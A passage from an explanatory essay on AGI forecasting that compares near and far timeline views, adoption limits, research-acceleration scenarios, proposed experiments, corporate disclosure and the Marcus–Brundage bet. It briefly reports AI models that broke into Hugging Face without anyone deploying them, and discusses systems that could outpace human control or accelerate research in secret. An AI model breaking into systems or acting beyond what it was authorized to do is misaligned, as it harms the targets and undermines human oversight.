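The two explanations overlap, because poor reliability and missing knowledge are also shortcomings of the models. Epoch AI's November trial, in which the newest models fell short on Epoch's own office work, favors Patel's explanation, because Epoch wanted to use them and no regulator stood in the way. If shortcomings like these are the main reason for slow adoption, a breakthrough in AI research could speed it up a great deal, and the past few years would be a poor guide. Laws, liability and old computer systems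 would still slow adoption. Narayanan now presents the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity. He says self-improvement could cause one, but he doesn't expect it to.

### A century of progress in a few years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to substitute for human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. In that case, medicine, weapons and surveillance would advance at once, and governments would have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

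By one measure, something like this has already happened in mathematics, where people and AI solved more of the most-discussed open problems in six months than in the previous three decades. But medical researchers, unlike mathematicians, have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. If a drug takes three years to discover and ten to test, instant discovery by AI would only cut the total from thirteen years to ten.

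AI could also help by finding many more drugs to test at the same time or by choosing ones less likely to fail. Medicine might then produce far more treatments per decade, if there were enough patients and doctors for the trials. A century of discoveries would be harder to compress into a decade if each discovery depended on earlier results, because only one round of ten-year trials would fit.

Trials take a long time, but Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators could change their procedures. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast for medicine depends heavily on the answers, and better AI would provide only some of them.

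More productive researchers don't guarantee faster progress either. Narayanan points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make the slowdown worse if everyone consults similar models and ends up with similar ideas. Researchers can also end up pursuing productivity instead of progress, because gains in productivity are obvious at once while progress becomes clear only in retrospect. This history concerns human researchers, so it is only weak evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse, who are writing about AI that replaces human researchers.

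### Jobs

Software companies adopted AI agents earlier than most, so they offer some of the best evidence about employment. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, delivering and maintaining it. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, a team could finish its projects at most one and a half times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor examined companies that blamed AI for layoffs and found that every one was under financial pressure and that AI was a convenient explanation. Marcus's examples of employers who announced AI-related cuts and then hired people again fit this account. But layoffs don't fully measure AI's effect, because employers can also stop hiring.

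Narayanan also points to translation, where AI was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. The number of human translators has still stayed roughly stable, because cheaper translation increases demand. This may not last if AI can do the remaining parts of the job. Past automation always left some tasks that only people could do, but the claim about AGI is that few such tasks would remain.

### Effects that don't need adoption

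Slow adoption limits only the effects that require someone to adopt AI. In Patel's November interview, Christiano argued that a system trained entirely inside a data center could still have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with or controlling it. Reed expects such a system to do badly outside the data center. He compares it to his experience with the board game Twilight Imperium, in which weeks of careful planning fail within minutes of play against real opponents.

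Who is right depends on which abilities a system would need. Reed's argument is strong for winning allies or running a government, which are hard to practice in a data center, but weak for breaking into computers, because a system can practice on real software and find out immediately whether an attack worked. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so even though no one there had decided to use them.

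## Which observations would tell the two views apart

An observation helps to decide between the near and far views only if it is much more likely under one than under the other. Suppose someone thinks the two views are equally probable, then sees something that had a 90 percent chance under the near view and an 80 percent chance under the far view. Their probability for the near view should rise only from 50 to 53 percent. With chances of 60 and 10 percent, it should rise to 86 percent. Most news about AI is closer to the first case.

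### Signs that fit both views

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past each other because they imagined automation differently. The report describes four possibilities:

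- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, and the gain in productivity rises from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold and then a hundredfold.
- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the next, and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI takes over some activities, such as coding, while the activities it can't do limit overall progress.
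- **Expanding pie:** People keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't do yet, so they remain central even if progress is very fast.

AI writes a rising share of code in all four, so that trend doesn't help in choosing between them, and the total amount of code helps little. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review was the bottleneck. On the far view that bottleneck will last, and on the near view AI will soon do the reviewing too.

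Higher benchmark scores have the same weakness, at least on tasks that a program can check. Marcus predicted in 2024 that methods based on formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields, and he sees the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as confirmation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, drew a much more alarming conclusion in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Both think checking was essential to the result, but they disagree about how much other work is similar enough for the methods to succeed. Proving another famous theorem wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

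Executives' statements are even weaker evidence. On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He had already declared AGI twice, according to Fortune (2026). The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said much the same as Huang, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Nvidia profits from enthusiasm about AI, so Huang had a reason to say AGI had arrived whichever view is right.

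Share prices don't settle the question either. Nvidia's share price fell 2 percent on the next trading day, which could mean that investors didn't believe Huang or that they had expected AGI all along.

### Observations on which the views differ

| Observation | If the far view is right | If the near view is right | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Settles at about twice the old rate, or falls back | Keeps rising | Epoch AI for released models; companies and their auditors for unreleased ones |
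| Progress when compute stops growing | Soon slows down | Continues, and may still accelerate | Companies, by experiment; outsiders, if a shortage or legal cap stops the growth |
| Tasks that nobody can check cheaply | Fall further behind mathematics and coding | Improve too, perhaps after a delay | Anyone who can pay experts to grade the work |
| Progress at other developers | Speeds up once as they adopt the same methods, or not at all | Keeps accelerating as their own AI researchers improve | Epoch AI and other outside evaluators |
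| Time between model generations | Stays at several months, with similar gains each time | Shrinks, or each generation brings a larger gain | Companies, and auditors who can see training records |
| Need for human researchers | Continues, as people find new work that AI can't do | Disappears, so a company could lose its researchers and hardly slow down | Companies, and auditors who can interview staff |

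METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before fits both columns of the first row. The views differ on whether the pace now settles or keeps rising, and that will take time to see. Suppose a company's models now gain 30 points a year on a capability index. If the pace has settled, they will gain 15 points in six months and 30 in a year. If the pace doubles over the year, they will gain about 18 and 43. The six-month difference of 3 points is smaller than the gap between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index, so one unusually good or bad model could hide it. The one-year difference of 13 points would be much harder to miss.

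A rising pace would still not prove a software-driven explosion while companies keep adding chips. The second row is the more direct test, but companies don't want to stop buying chips, so outsiders may have to wait for a shortage or a cap.

For work that is hard to check, evaluators can repeat the same tasks with each new generation of models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of games at its basic difficulty, while AI still fell short on Epoch AI's own office work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes tests such as a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the nature of the gap between AI's performance on easy-to-check and hard-to-check work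 among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. If the gap kept widening, AGI would look further away, though AI research could still accelerate if enough of it is easy to check.

Comparing developers is hard because they copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, so a company that is behind can speed up just by catching up. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier than any Gemini model had been since February, which could reflect catching up or the start of Google's own acceleration. A widening lead over openly available models would be better evidence of acceleration. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best of those models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Toner and colleagues think that gap might grow if AI research starts to compound, but the public would see only part of it if companies didn't release their best models.

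Release dates are a poor measure of generation time because training runs overlap. An auditor would need to know when a model began helping with research and when the first model developed with its help was ready to help with research too.

Layoffs of researchers would probably come late. Toner and colleagues warn that AI could sideline employees before hiring and firing patterns change. They suggest watching how often people step in to correct AI's work, and how compute is split between AI-designed and human-designed experiments. A company that gives AI-designed experiments most of its chips must think highly of AI's research taste. If a company laid off junior engineers while hiring scientists, that would suggest it expected to automate engineering soon but not the choice of what to study.

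### Experiments on compute, scale and data

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more ambitious version that would also vary AI labour. Either experiment could help estimate how much research depends on chips, and the answer could reverse the forecast. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if chips have a weight of two thirds and labour can replace them only moderately well (an elasticity σ of 1), they must divide all their estimates of r by three. The highest, 1.89 for language models, then falls to 0.63, which is low enough that the feedback fades.

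The teams would have to differ greatly in how much labour or how many chips they have. With equal weights for chips and labour, doubling a team's labour raises its research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold if it is 1, and 1.46-fold if it is 2. Ordinary differences in skill between teams would obscure such small gaps. With ten times the labour, the figures are 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3, which an experiment might be able to tell apart. Teams also share results, so a team with few chips could benefit from other teams' experiments, which would make chips look less important than they are.

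For a company, the main drawback would be slower work on the teams that got fewer chips. A small public version would be cheap. TasteVal's runs cost $282 each on average, so running its eight tasks ten times at each of three chip budgets would cost very roughly $68,000. This would show how AI researchers cope with fewer chips on small projects, but not whether the same holds for work on frontier models.

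Parts of this design already exist. METR's developer trials randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI, but they didn't vary the supply of chips, and they measured time per task instead of research progress. OpenAI has asked its researchers how much staff or compute they would give up to keep frontier AI. Asking them costs almost nothing, but their answers are guesses.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of chips matters less. The full test needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which almost no one outside the leading companies has. DeepSeek-V3's final run took 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, training such a model once with a new method and once without it would cost about $11 million, and that would test only one method on a model from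 2024. Forethought's comparison of the LSTM with the transformer covers much smaller scales.

Another experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better data. The simplest design is to train an old and a new algorithm on both old and new data, which takes at least four training runs. Patel and a Princeton student made a comparison of this kind and attributed more of the progress to data than to network design.

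Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the question, partly because researchers might still interpret the results with a flawed model. They also suggest looking at where past improvements came from. If most came from companies with a lot of compute, chips are probably a serious limit. If the same few people kept producing them, rare talent may matter more.

### What companies could disclose

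Much of the evidence in the table exists only inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports, to officials and outside auditors, for three purposes:

- **To judge how likely an explosion is:** how far compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes such as training runs hold back progress, and how spending divides between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers.
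- **To notice when one begins:** the share of research contributions that come from AI, and the pace of progress, for example in the efficiency of algorithms.
- **To judge whether people remain in control:** how a company decides to use AI more widely in its research, where AI affects high-stakes decisions, who oversees it, and what has gone wrong.

The spending figures would be especially useful because estimates of r depend on them, and outsiders have had to guess them. Chan and colleagues admit they have no precise definition of an explosion, so detecting the start of one would be hard even with full reports. They say current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. They also suggest independent evaluators could test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company, as US regulators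 do at nuclear plants and banks.

Toner and colleagues favor more disclosure too, but warn that strict legal requirements could have drawbacks. Some workshop participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally with agencies. Legal requirements might make companies more guarded by giving their lawyers more say over what they share. A fixed list of indicators could also go out of date. One compromise is for companies to give the government detailed figures and the public a general summary.

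### Whether the evidence would arrive in time

The CSET workshop included people from both sides, such as Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. It concluded that evidence might not settle their dispute in advance, because each side's assumptions let it explain away unwelcome results. If someone who expects slow progress points out that models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can reply that the models only need better software around them. If AI then automates more tasks, the first person can say that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and that progress will stop when they run out.

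AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard software, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Better software was most of what the model needed to do well on the test. But Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, replied that success on these puzzles isn't proof of AGI and that the model would probably do best where results are easy to verify.

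Toner and colleagues also worry that the warning could come late. They arrange the work of AI research on a ladder, from engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting the direction of research. AI might make visible progress on the top rungs only shortly before it automates everything. They suggest measuring how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs, though that helps only if the top rungs aren't a different kind of problem. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. TasteVal, *IdeaTaste* and the shadow evaluations have since begun to measure progress there, so the warning time may be longer than Toner and colleagues feared.

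An intelligence explosion could still come with little warning. In the worst case considered at the workshop, research accelerates enormously in secret, and outsiders notice only when the resulting systems start to act in the world. Participants disagreed widely about how likely an explosion was, but broadly agreed that one was possible and that governments should prepare now.

### A bet with terms fixed in advance

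One way to stop people from explaining results away is to make them agree beforehand on what would count. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published such an agreement. In Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage bets that by then AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
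- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-caliber books
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
- translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

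Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if Marcus wins. At those odds, an ordinary gambler in Brundage's position would need to be more than about 91 percent sure of winning. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance.

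A panel of judges will decide whether it is technically feasible for AI to do each task at modest cost, using about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of effort as a guide. AI can pass a task even if nobody has tried it by the deadline. Some tailoring is allowed, but not ten completely separate systems.

Marcus's own scores have been inconsistent. In summer 2026, Marcus counted at most two tasks that AI could do. In September, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of them, as far as Marcus knew, in a line quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. This latest score predates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The last task now looks within reach, since OpenAI has already used GPT-6 Astra to formalize its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, though the judges would require success on all of 20 papers from different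 areas of mathematics.

The bet is a better test of AGI than of take-off. For Brundage to win, AI can fail at most two tasks, so it must succeed at one or more of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, on which judges could easily disagree. Even if AI automated all of AI research by the end of 2027, Brundage could still lose because its novels weren't good enough.

Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten forecasts made in January. Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80 percent chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of doing the harder one. If the forecasts were well calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, so the results can reveal both too much caution and too much confidence. But one forecast was hard to score. Cotra had predicted that AI wouldn't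 be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal, decided in the summer that this had clearly been wrong, and then found the case more ambiguous.

A forecast about take-off could avoid some of that ambiguity by using a number instead of a task. For example, both sides could state how many points they expect a developer's best model to gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index during 2027, as long as they agree on which version of the index to use.
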